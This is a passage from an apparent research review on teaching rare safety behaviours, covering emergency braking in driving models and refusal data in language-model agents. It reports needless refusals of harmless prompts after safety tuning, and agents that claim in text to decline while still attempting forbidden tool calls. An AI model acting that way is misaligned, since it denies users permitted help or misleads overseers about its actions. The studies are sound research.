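| Safety gain, animals | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score, out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The first row covers all four warning times. Its scenes were new, but their pedestrians and cars came from the same collection of 3D models used in training. The animal scenes are a better test of whether the model learned to brake for anything in its way, because the training set had no animals. The gain was still large on 291 scenes with a camel, horse, cow, deer or sheep.

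The third row rules out the possibility that the model reacts to traces of editing. It uses 308 real images of a car waiting behind a stationary vehicle, and the researchers changed only the speed and recent motion reported to the model. The model scored 54.2%, but braking alone could not have scored more than 75%. In a quarter of the scenes, the model had half a second's warning at a reported speed of at least 36 km/h, and a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in the available distance only below 29 km/h.

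The new behaviour is still far from reliable. In the released version of ReCogDrive, plans made without seeing the object were safe less than 1% of the time. If the same is true of the retrained version, a gain of 41.4 points leaves more than half of its plans unsafe. For comparison, about 94% of the NAVSIM scenes had enough room to brake.

Needless braking seems to have stayed limited. On the original scenes, the retrained model planned to travel at least 20% less distance than before retraining in only 0.9% of cases, and it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². If a car made two plans a second, this rate would still produce about 65 shortened plans an hour. Some of them may have been justified, and the car may correct others by replanning before they have much effect.

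These tests were all open-loop, meaning the model produced one plan for a recorded moment and no car carried it out. Replanning could help a driver who reacts late, but Cercola and colleagues found collisions in closed-loop driving even when there was ample time to react. A closed-loop test would show whether the retrained head keeps braking once the car has begun to slow, when its input includes a recent speed absent from most ordinary driving.

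### How this differs from retraining a final layer

In both cases, training does not change the features, only how the network turns them into an output. Final-layer retraining works when the features already capture the relevant distinction and the data show which features to rely on. ReCogDrive's improvement suggests that its frozen features already captured the relevant distinction for objects blocking the road. The hazardous and benign examples were designed to show which features to rely on.

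| | Classifier retraining (cRT) | ReCogDrive experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Part retrained | One linear layer | A diffusion transformer that generates paths |
| Data for rare cases | The same images, drawn more often | New edited scenes |
| Correct outputs | Existing labels | Calculated braking |
| Test | Single images | Single plans |

The conclusions we can draw about the features depend on the size of the head. A linear layer can succeed only if a weighted sum of the features separates the classes. A diffusion transformer can combine features in much more complicated ways, so it may have used simpler information about shapes and positions to compute that the path was blocked. The experiment therefore shows that the frozen features contained enough information, but not that they already represented the hazard in a simple form.

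A larger head can also memorise more of its training data, which may be why accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues replaced the final layer with a deeper network. ReCogDrive trained its head on thousands of hazardous examples with many different people and vehicles, which probably reduced this risk.

Theodoridis and colleagues report no comparison with training the whole network on the same data, in the main text or the appendix. Full training might have done better, or it might have damaged ordinary driving. They also did not test re-balancing the original recordings without adding hazards. Nobody can yet say, therefore, how much of the 41-point gain came from freezing the features, from the new scenes or from their equal share in training.

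Re-balancing alone would probably have relied on very few examples. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, for moments when a car was still heading at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a handful, because human drivers usually slow down long before then.

### What happens when robots keep some layers frozen

Robot experiments have made the comparison with full training that is missing for ReCogDrive, but on ordinary tasks. In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted NavDP, a policy that guides a robot through buildings and generates paths with a 16-layer diffusion network. They froze the part that processes images and used reinforcement learning to train different numbers of the later layers. They then tested each policy on 1,111 navigation tasks in simulated homes not used in training.

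| Part trained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Last two layers and the action head | 57.3% ± 1.4 |
| Last five layers and the action head | 58.7% ± 1.4 |
| Whole network | 52.0% ± 6.6 |

These results are closed-loop, so they measure what the robot did and not only what it planned. Training part of the network helped, but training all of it did not improve the average and made results much less consistent across three random seeds. The difference between two and five layers is too small to favour either. A smaller learning rate might have fixed full training, as it partly did for Kang and colleagues. Sheng and colleagues also tried the five-layer version on a four-legged robot, which completed 14 of 20 trials, up from 10. With so few trials, chance could easily explain that difference.

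Training the whole network can fail much more badly. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms and hands by behaviour cloning, then continued with reinforcement learning. When they updated the whole network, success fell to nearly zero, even with very small learning rates. The network shared its features with a second network, which estimated future reward and started from random weights. The second network's early errors destroyed the features learned from the demonstrations.

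Freezing the features prevented this collapse, but training only the layers above them was often not enough. On a door-opening task, success rose from 75% to 97.9%. On picking up a cube and turning a pen, it rose from 30% to just over 50%, but policies that started out better did not improve. On the other four tasks, success never exceeded that of the cloned policy.

Alakuijala and colleagues had more success with a residual policy, which keeps the cloned policy's action u and learns a correction a, and the robot carries out u + a. *Dejavu* (2025) used a similar correction on top of a frozen VLA. This correction worked better than a small head that chose the whole action.

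A residual policy is attractive for emergencies because its correction can stay close to zero in normal operation. But Alakuijala and colleagues scale corrections by how much the demonstrated actions vary, and rare actions add little to that variation. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² in one of 1,000 steps and not at all in the rest, the standard deviation is only 0.25 m/s². An emergency stop would then need a correction of about 32 standard deviations, so a developer would have to choose a different scale.

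### Freezing can cut the connection to the features

Whether a frozen network can support a new behaviour also depends on how the head reads the features. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT, a robot VLA, did not work at all with its vision-language part frozen. OpenVLA-OFT uses extra tokens to gather information for the head. These tokens start as zeros and stay untrained when the vision-language part is frozen. The VLA-Adapter model has separate tokens that are still trained, so the rest of its vision-language part can stay frozen. A developer who tried only OpenVLA-OFT might wrongly conclude that the features were inadequate.

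*Freeze, Share, Shrink* (2025) instead froze the action network after training it on robot movements without camera images, then trained only the pathway that brings in information about the scene. One frozen action network worked as well as normally trained ones across all the tasks in two robot benchmarks. Freezing worked when scene information adjusted the network's internal signals from outside, but performance collapsed when the information entered through attention layers, because the weights that read the scene were then frozen too.

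This suggests that if a car detects a pedestrian but does not brake, a developer might need to retrain only the connection between the features and the head. Nobody has tested this idea for rare safety behaviours. The robot policies in these experiments also learned from demonstrations of the tasks they had to perform, so they did not have to connect a familiar scene to an action they had rarely seen.

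Another option is to train the whole network and then undo part of the change. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, trained general robot policies on 45 to 100 demonstrations of a new task. The policies overfitted to those demonstrations and gradually lost other skills. The researchers then averaged the weights from before and after this training:

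θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

With a suitable α between 0 and 1, the merged policy kept most of its old skills and performed the new task more reliably with unfamiliar objects, positions and camera views. On real robots, success in these conditions was about 40% higher on average than with the best earlier methods. Merging only the language-model part was often enough, which suggests that much of the damage from full training occurs there and not in the head. For an emergency behaviour, a developer would have to check that averaging does not weaken the reaction along with the unwanted changes.

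### When the representation is at fault

Freezing everything except the action head preserves what a model learned from large collections of images and text, but it also preserves the gaps in that knowledge. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, describes freezing as a trade-off, because training the full model lets its features adapt to what a particular robot sees.

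Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *SeqVLA*, found a case where training the vision-language part as well helped. Their robot packs a salad in seven stages and has to recognise when each stage is finished. To detect this, they added a classifier to π0, an existing robot policy. The classifier is a single linear layer that reads 1,024 features from the action head. They compared freezing the vision-language part with training the full model, and trained the classifier either together with the actions or afterwards. Training everything together gave the clearest and most reliable signals. One possible reason is that a partly filled container looks much like a nearly full one, and the original training rarely required features that distinguish them.

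*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) focuses on improving the representation. Its method, VLAct, trains the deeper layers of the vision-language part on robot data with several action heads at once, then discards all the heads. For each new task, the model gets a fresh head and is trained with the same procedure as the models it is compared with, so any advantage must come from the representation.

Driving models show signs of a similar gap for stationary vehicles. When Theodoridis and colleagues placed a stopped car in the path, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often planned to keep its distance, as if the car were moving. In AlpaSim, the readouts used by Cercola and colleagues also separated vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. Two different methods therefore point to the same weakness,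 although a model's features may contain information that its explanation omits.

Some models' inputs lack information the action head needs, so their representations lack it too. ReCogDrive receives a single image, which cannot directly show whether the vehicle ahead is moving. Its retrained head can learn that a vehicle is too close for the car's speed, but a moving vehicle at that distance may require only gentle braking. More training of the head would not recover the missing motion, so the developer would have to add earlier frames or another sensor.

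## Do reinforcement learning and training on the agent's own failures help?

Theodoridis and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to brake by calculating the right speed for each hazardous scene and using it as a training target. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these targets, because a reward for avoiding the collision could distinguish the model's good plans from its bad ones. But a reward can strengthen only the actions a policy produces, and a policy trained on ordinary driving may almost never produce a plan to stop.

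### When no plan in the group is safe

ReCogDrive's developers used a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same scene. The model samples a group of plans, and plan i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training raises the probability of plans with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative weights. If every plan in the group earns the same reward, the comparison yields no gradient, so the model learns nothing from the scene.

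Suppose the model produces a safe stop with probability p = 0.001. A group of G plans then contains at least one safe stop with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

This is 0.8% for a group of 8 and about 3% for a group of 32. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 plans for a single scene.

A group that does contain a safe stop gives a strong signal. If one plan out of 32 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the safe plan gets a weight of about 5.6 and each of the others gets −0.18. GRPO therefore already emphasises rare successes, and the difficulty is finding one.

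Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this happens. They inserted pedestrians and cars into 300 scenes, 100 for each type of object, and sampled plans from the version of ReCogDrive trained only by imitation. They scored the plans with the driving score used as the reward in ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning stage. That stage uses groups of 8 plans.

| Object in the path | Any gradient, 8 plans | Any gradient, 32 plans | Would reinforce a safe plan, 8 plans | Would reinforce a safe plan, 32 plans |
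|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 29.0% | 53.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Standing pedestrian | 9.0% | 26.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Stationary car | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 12.7% | 26.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Most of the gradients would have reinforced the wrong plans, because the driving score is based on a simulation of how a car would follow each plan. The simulated car often misses the pedestrian, or only grazes them from the side, even when the plan runs straight into them. The gradients from only 4 of the 300 scenes would have made a safe plan more likely.

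Larger groups help less than the formula implies. If every scene had been equally likely to produce a plan with a different reward, increasing the group size from 8 plans to 32 would have raised the share of groups with a gradient from 12.7% to about 42%. The share rose to only 26.3%, so some scenes must be much harder to learn from than others. For stationary cars, 3,200 plans produced no gradient.

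These figures describe the start of training, since Theodoridis and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on the hazardous scenes. During such training, a policy that learned to brake for crossing pedestrians might begin to brake for cars as well. They also did not test two possible changes to the training. A reward that was also lower for faster impacts could distinguish weak braking from none, even if every plan ended in a collision. Reinforcement learning could also come after teaching braking by imitation, as they did, when many groups would contain both safe and unsafe plans.

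### Better driving scores, weaker reactions

Reinforcement learning on ordinary scenes may even weaken an emergency reaction. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the released versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM, which cover every stage of each model's training. The table gives each version's safety gain, in percentage points, from seeing the object with two seconds' warning. It covers only speeds below 20 km/h, because the gain was close to zero for every version at higher speeds.

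| Model and latest training stage | Ordinary driving score | Gain, crossing pedestrian | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, vision-language training | 84.1 | +2.38 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | +0.85 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.51 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | +0.45 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
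| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +0.40 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

Every gain shrank with each stage, while the ordinary driving score rose. A developer who picked the version with the highest driving score would therefore get the one that reacts least.

The evidence that training caused the decline is weaker than the pattern suggests. The largest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two stages, coincides with a change of action head. The differences for crossing pedestrians are small, and the comparison covers only two models. Training is still a plausible cause, because a reward calculated on scenes without emergencies does nothing to preserve the agent's reaction to them.

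### Learning from an uneven log

Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, so the agent cannot try anything new during training. This avoids dangerous experiments on the road, but it creates another problem. The agent may overestimate an action that is missing from the log, and no trial will correct the error. Most methods therefore penalise departures from the recorded behaviour β:

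maximise (expected reward of π) − α × (distance between π and β)

A larger α keeps the policy π closer to the log.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, studied logs in which some states appear far more often than others. The frequency of the x-th most common state is proportional to 1/x^η, so a larger η means a more uneven log. The actions logged in common states are a mix of good and bad, while those in rare states are mostly expert actions.

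Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, has a setting, α, that controls how closely it keeps to the logged actions, and a single α may not suit every part of a log. In one test, a maze of four rooms, most logged moves in the first room were poor, but the few logged moves in the last room were nearly perfect. With α = 5, CQL found its way out of the first room but failed in the last, where it departed from the logged moves on too little evidence. With α = 20, it succeeded in the last room but copied the poor moves in the first.

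In a harder maze with a simulated walking robot, CQL's score fell from 60 to 20 as the log became more uneven. Jiang and colleagues also tried prioritised replay, which draws a step more often if the agent's estimate of its value has a large error. This made CQL worse even with the mildest imbalance. They think re-sampling changed the behaviour that the penalty keeps the policy close to.

The paper's own method adds to each state the average of ten similar states from a second dataset. Its performance fell less as the imbalance grew, but it also failed on the most uneven version of the maze. The improvement came partly from the second dataset, so it does not show that better use of the original log would be enough.

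In the mazes, the rare states lie on the route to the goal, so an agent that fails in them gets a low score. But an agent that cannot make an emergency stop can still score well, because most trips do not require one.

Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, studied a shortage of good trajectories rather than of particular states. They mixed trajectories from competent policies, in some cases only 1% of the total, with trajectories from a policy that acted at random. An agent that stays close to such data imitates mostly random actions.

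To avoid this, Hong and colleagues train a network to give each recorded step a weight w(s, a), chosen to increase the average of w(s, a) × r(s, a), where r is the reward. A penalty keeps the weight flowing into each state matched to the weight on that state, as if a single better policy had produced the data. The offline method then applies these weights to its whole objective. Across 72 imbalanced datasets, they report substantial improvements over uniform sampling.

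A simpler method, tested for comparison, favours whole trajectories with high total reward. It worked well when all runs began in similar positions but lost much of its advantage when the starting positions varied. A poor policy that happens to start next to the goal also earns a high reward, so the method favoured some trajectories that succeeded by luck.

The same problem could affect emergency driving. A trip on a clear road may earn more reward than one on which the driver has to stop for a child, however well the driver stops. Favouring trips with high total reward could then make good emergency stops even rarer in training. To avoid this, the weights would have to favour trips on which the driver handled a bad situation well. Hong and colleagues did not test this case, but it shows why having few good trajectories is a different problem from having few examples of a particular behaviour.

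### Drawing critical moments more often

A more direct approach is to identify critical moments in the log and draw them more often. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compared several ways of doing this. The agents learned with CQL from more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes, then drove in Waymax, a closed-loop simulator. They did not process camera images but received the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Guillen-Perez used three measures of how critical a moment was:

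- hand-written danger rules, which look for sudden changes in acceleration or another vehicle on a converging course, for example
- disagreement between five small models, each trained to imitate drivers on a different part of the data
- the rarity of the driver's action

Each measure increased the sampling of either single steps or whole scenes.

| Sampling | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
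| Uniform, CQL alone | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| Uniform, CQL with an imitation loss | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| Danger rules, single steps | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Danger rules, whole scenes | 11.5% | 25.5% |
| Model disagreement, single steps | 5.5% | 15.0% |
| Model disagreement, whole scenes | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| Rare actions, single steps | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| Rare actions, whole scenes | 9.0% | 17.0% |

Guillen-Perez highlights the fall in collisions from 16.0% to 5.5%. However, the agents trained with critical sampling also appear to have used the imitation loss, so 14.0% is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, every method reduced collisions, but sampling whole scenes by the danger rules slightly increased the share of drives that left the road.

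The results need replication. They come from a preprint by one researcher, and the published rates have no error bars. Every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which would be natural with 200 test scenes but is odd with the stated 1,000. If there were only 200, the difference between 5.5% and 6.5% would be two collisions, and the difference between 5.5% and 14.0% would be 17 (11 versus 28). The larger difference is hard to explain by chance in the choice of test scenes, though variation between training runs could also contribute.

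The result for rare actions also differs from that of Wen and colleagues, whose policies completed fewer drives when rare actions had more weight. Their policies saw past images and could reduce their loss by copying the previous action. The Waymax agents saw only the current scene and also learned from a reward that penalised getting too close to others. Either difference might explain the different results, but nobody has tested them separately.

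It's also unclear why critical sampling helped here when prioritised replay made Jiang and colleagues' agent worse. Guillen-Perez calculated the sampling scores before training, while prioritised replay keeps updating its scores as the agent's errors change. The driving log also came from real drivers, so most of the actions that critical sampling emphasised were probably reasonable.

### Learning from situations the agent creates

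Critical sampling reuses moments that human drivers recorded. It cannot show an agent how to recover from a mistake that those drivers never made. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues designed to limit compounding errors, collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
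4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

Suppose a car tends to follow other vehicles too closely. Re-sampling might show it a recorded stop ten times instead of once, but the recorded driver began that stop from a safe distance. DAgger would add what the expert would do from the shorter distance that this car actually keeps.

People can find it difficult to say what they would do when they are not in control. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. This produces continuous recordings of a correction instead of isolated answers.

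Using old data better can help more than collecting new data. In Wen and colleagues' driving tests, giving more weight to changes of action in the original recordings worked better than DAgger. DAgger also doesn't make emergencies the agent doesn't cause any more common. If a child runs into the road on one trip in 1,000, then 1,000 practice trips will include about one such emergency, and a developer who wants more has to create them.

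### Traffic that adapts to the driver

One way to create emergencies is to train an attacker that controls another vehicle and tries to make the driving agent fail. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0, which trains the two in turn. The attacker proposes several paths for the other vehicle, and a program estimates the reward J that the driver would earn against each one. It then chooses a path with probability proportional to

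exp(−J / τ)

The attacker nearly always chooses the path that is worst for the driver when τ is very small, and chooses almost at random when τ is large. It then learns to propose more paths that lower the driver's reward, with a penalty for departing too far from ordinary traffic. As the driver improves, the attacks change to target its remaining weaknesses.

A moderate value of τ = 0.1 worked best. The researchers suggest that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the driver early in training. This resembles the problem with GRPO, because a driver that crashes no matter what it does learns little about which action was better.

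The experiments used six reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents in the MetaDrive simulator, using scenes based on recorded traffic. The table gives averages over the algorithms, each run with five random seeds.

| Traffic during training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, ADV-0 attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 69.2% |
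| Attacks from fixed rules | 20.1% | 33.1% | 68.2% |
| CAT, an earlier attack method | 18.3% | 33.2% | 72.0% |
| ADV-0 without attacker learning | 16.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% |
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 74.2% |

The agents trained with full ADV-0 also crashed less often under an attack method that none of the agents had trained against. They crashed in 26.3% of cases, compared with 33.9% for agents trained only on recorded traffic. Their ordinary performance did not suffer in this experiment. Applying ADV-0 to two existing path planners reduced their crash rates from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%, with some reported loss of efficiency.

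The agents were also tested on dangerous scenes taken from real traffic records. When the surrounding traffic could react, the near-miss rate was 63.5% after full ADV-0 training and 89.5% after training on recorded traffic alone. This result is better evidence than success against generated attacks, because the attacker did not create these scenes.

The paper also proves a lower bound on real-world reward, but the bound is too loose to guarantee safety. It starts from the reward under attack and subtracts

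(γ√2 / (1 − γ)) × V_max × √KL

where γ is the discount on future rewards, V_max is the highest value any state can have, and KL measures how far the attacker departs from ordinary traffic. With a common choice of γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 140. Even a small divergence of 0.01 would lead the bound to subtract 14 times V_max.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem, but these agents still crashed in about one in six scenes with recorded traffic, and a much better driver might not gain as much. The researchers have not yet applied the method to agents that drive from camera images, which can fail because they do not recognise a hazard.

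### Letting an expert take over

Another way to obtain useful examples is to let an expert take control as danger develops. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, automate the decision about when to do so. Several networks predict what will happen after the agent's intended action. The program combines the predicted safety cost c with the networks' uncertainty σ into a risk score

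F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where β sets the balance between them. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold, which falls if recent predictions have been inaccurate.

Suppose β is 0.5, c is 0.2 and σ is 0.6, so F is 0.4. If the threshold is 0.7 in familiar surroundings and 0.3 in unfamiliar ones, the expert takes over only in the unfamiliar ones. The agent later learns from the expert's actions by imitation. It also continues reinforcement learning with a penalty for high risk scores.

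Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations, and task performance comparable to that of strong existing policies, in tests that included pedestrians hidden from view. But the method depends on the networks' predictions. If all the networks have learned from ordinary driving and confidently predict that the road will stay clear, the risk score will be low and the expert will not take over.

FailPoint-X tests what takeovers contribute under more controlled conditions. Li and colleagues collected 629 failures of one version of π0.5, a robot VLA, on simulated household tasks and set aside 384 for testing. For the rest, one person marked the short period in which each failure began, and a program restored the simulator to ten moments within that period. From each moment, the same person took control and tried to finish the task. The researchers trained on 2,320 of the 2,400 successful recoveries.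 The person spent 5.4 hours marking failures and 14.0 hours actively controlling the robot.

The researchers then trained several versions of the policy for the same number of updates. They tested recovery by restarting each version in the middle of failures it had not trained on, and tested ordinary performance from the usual starting positions. The recovery figures cover the three easiest difficulty levels, while the ordinary performance figures cover all five.

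| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from ordinary starts | Same, with a stricter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Recoveries and failed attempts, with learned values | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

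More training on the old demonstrations hardly changed recovery, while training on the new recoveries raised it by 29.4 percentage points over that control (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7), so the gain did not come merely from longer training. The experiment did not test whether drawing the most relevant old demonstrations more often might also help. It also cannot separate the effect of the human's actions from the effect of training on the states in which failures occur.

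Learning from the failed attempts as well added only 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.1. This method estimated how valuable each action was and drew the more valuable ones more often in training. On average, it gave human recoveries less weight than the robot's actions around its failures, which was the opposite of what was intended. The recoveries still made up 94.7% of the training draws because there were so many more of them. Li and colleagues do not claim that the weights explain the small gain.

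Ordinary performance fell substantially, partly because the human operator's commands moved the arm more slowly than those in the original demonstrations. Training on recoveries alone produced 61 successes from ordinary starts, but 59 of them came after the stricter time limit. Mixing in demonstrations preserved more ordinary performance under the generous limit but made little difference under the stricter one. A developer might instead keep the original policy for normal operation and switch to the recovery policy after a failure, but would need a reliable way to detect the failure.

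These results come from one original policy, one operator and one training run for each version. They also varied widely between tasks, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 73.6. Li and colleagues did not compare the recoveries with new ordinary demonstrations that took the same amount of operator time, so the most efficient use of that time remains unknown.

The robot also failed often, which made examples easy to collect, and it had time to try again after many failures, such as dropping a cup. A car cannot undo a collision with a pedestrian, so takeovers for emergency braking would have to begin while the car could still stop. The training target might also need to start braking earlier than the human did, because a policy that copies the recording will learn the human's reaction delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay.

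## How much does the share of safety examples matter in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, and a program runs some of that text as tool calls, such as fetching a web page or sending an email. Its rare safety-critical behaviours include declining a request, stopping partway through a task, and asking the user for confirmation. These behaviours may appear in few training examples, and they take up very little of the text in each one.

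### A decision in a few tokens

The usual training loss is an average over tokens. Suppose the record of a long task has 10,000 tokens, and the agent uses 20 of them to decline to delete a customer database. Those 20 tokens get 0.2% of the weight in the loss, and a developer would have to multiply their weight by 499 to match the other 9,980 tokens combined. If the loss covers only what the agent writes, and tool outputs fill half the record, the 20 tokens get 0.4% of the weight.

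Refusals can also carry less weight in the training loss because they are short. If half the records in a dataset are refusals of 50 tokens and half are completed tasks of 5,000, refusals make up 50% of the examples but only 1% of the tokens. Averaging the loss within each record first would restore refusals to half the total weight, but a 20-token decision inside a long record would still carry little.

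The first few tokens of a refusal matter most. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Once a response opens this way, the rest of the refusal usually follows. If three tokens determine whether the model refuses, they account for 0.03% of the weight in the 10,000-token record.

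Hahm and colleagues then made a fine-tuned agent begin every response with "I can't". The agent went from refusing none of the harmful web tasks to refusing all of them, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. These opening words can produce a refusal, but the agent still has to learn when to use them.

A behaviour can be reliable even if it accounts for only a small share of the loss. Minecraft agents learned to craft a wooden pickaxe from very few examples, probably because the situation made the right action obvious. The right action may be just as obvious when a request is openly harmful, but it may be less so when a harmful step comes in the middle of an ordinary task.

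### Small shares of safety examples in chat models

Early evidence on the share of safety data comes from chat models. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies. Safety examples made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the data.

With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds.

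The number of safety examples and their share rose together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The form of the examples also mattered. Models that learned to decline harmful questions still complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeated this recipe on newer models with 1,000 safety examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The trade-off was much worse in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe responses across a broader set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but needless refusals rose from 2% to 74%.

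*DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while training models on mathematics problems. In some cases, harmful requests succeeded more often when the share was larger. One suggested reason is that the models overfitted to the limited range of risks in the safety examples. Safer models also generally refused more harmless prompts.

The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples matched to features of the harmful ones limited needless refusals better than about 22,000 general instructions. Theodoridis and colleagues used similar contrasts when they taught a driving model to brake for an object in its path but not for the same object beside it.

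The wording of the safe replies matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples and found fewer needless refusals at every size when the replies gave only reasons, without an explicit refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) separately varied the number of safety examples and the number of harmless examples that resemble them, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. This equal split suited one method and its data, and the other results give little reason to expect it to suit every model.

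### How later training weakens refusals

A developer who adapts a safe model to a new task often uses data with no safety examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of harmless data of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on common instruction datasets, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

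One pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised this rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in safety examples recovered only part of the loss:

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 5.5% |
| Alpaca alone | 31.8% |
| Alpaca and 250 safety examples | 21.8% |
| Alpaca and 500 safety examples | 19.7% |
| Alpaca and 1,000 safety examples | 22.1% |

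Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with it. They also point out that the original model had learned safety partly through reinforcement learning, which a few hundred examples may not replace.

How a model first learned to refuse may affect how long the behaviour lasts. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training on 400 harmless conversations raised one safety-tuned model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12.

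Hahm and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to act as agents on ordinary demonstrations of web navigation. The table gives each result before and after training.

| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
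| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Every model completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. GLM and Qwen had refused hardly any before training, so they probably became more dangerous mainly because they became more capable. There is better evidence that training weakens refusal in code generation, where refusals fell in all five models tested and harmful completions rose by 9 to 28 percentage points. The drop in refusals resembles what happened in the driving models whose reactions weakened across training stages as their ordinary scores improved.

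### Does refusal in conversation carry over to tools?

An agent can decline a request in words and still carry out the harmful action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. Every model sometimes declined a request in its final text even though it had attempted a forbidden tool call. This still happened in 219 cases when the system prompt told the agents to check that each action was authorised. Blocking forbidden calls reduced information leaks but did not make the agents attempt fewer of these calls.

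Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on written refusals changes tool use. They gave seven open-weight models a tool that fetches a specified web page, along with 296 harmful requests and matching requests to summarise the same page. Before that training, the models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful tool calls.

They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful replies. None of these examples involved a tool.

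| Model | Change in harmful calls | Benign calls after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 points | 94.9–99.0% |
| Hermes-3 | −54.8 points | 94.9–99.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −61.5 points | 94.9–99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fell | 80.7% |

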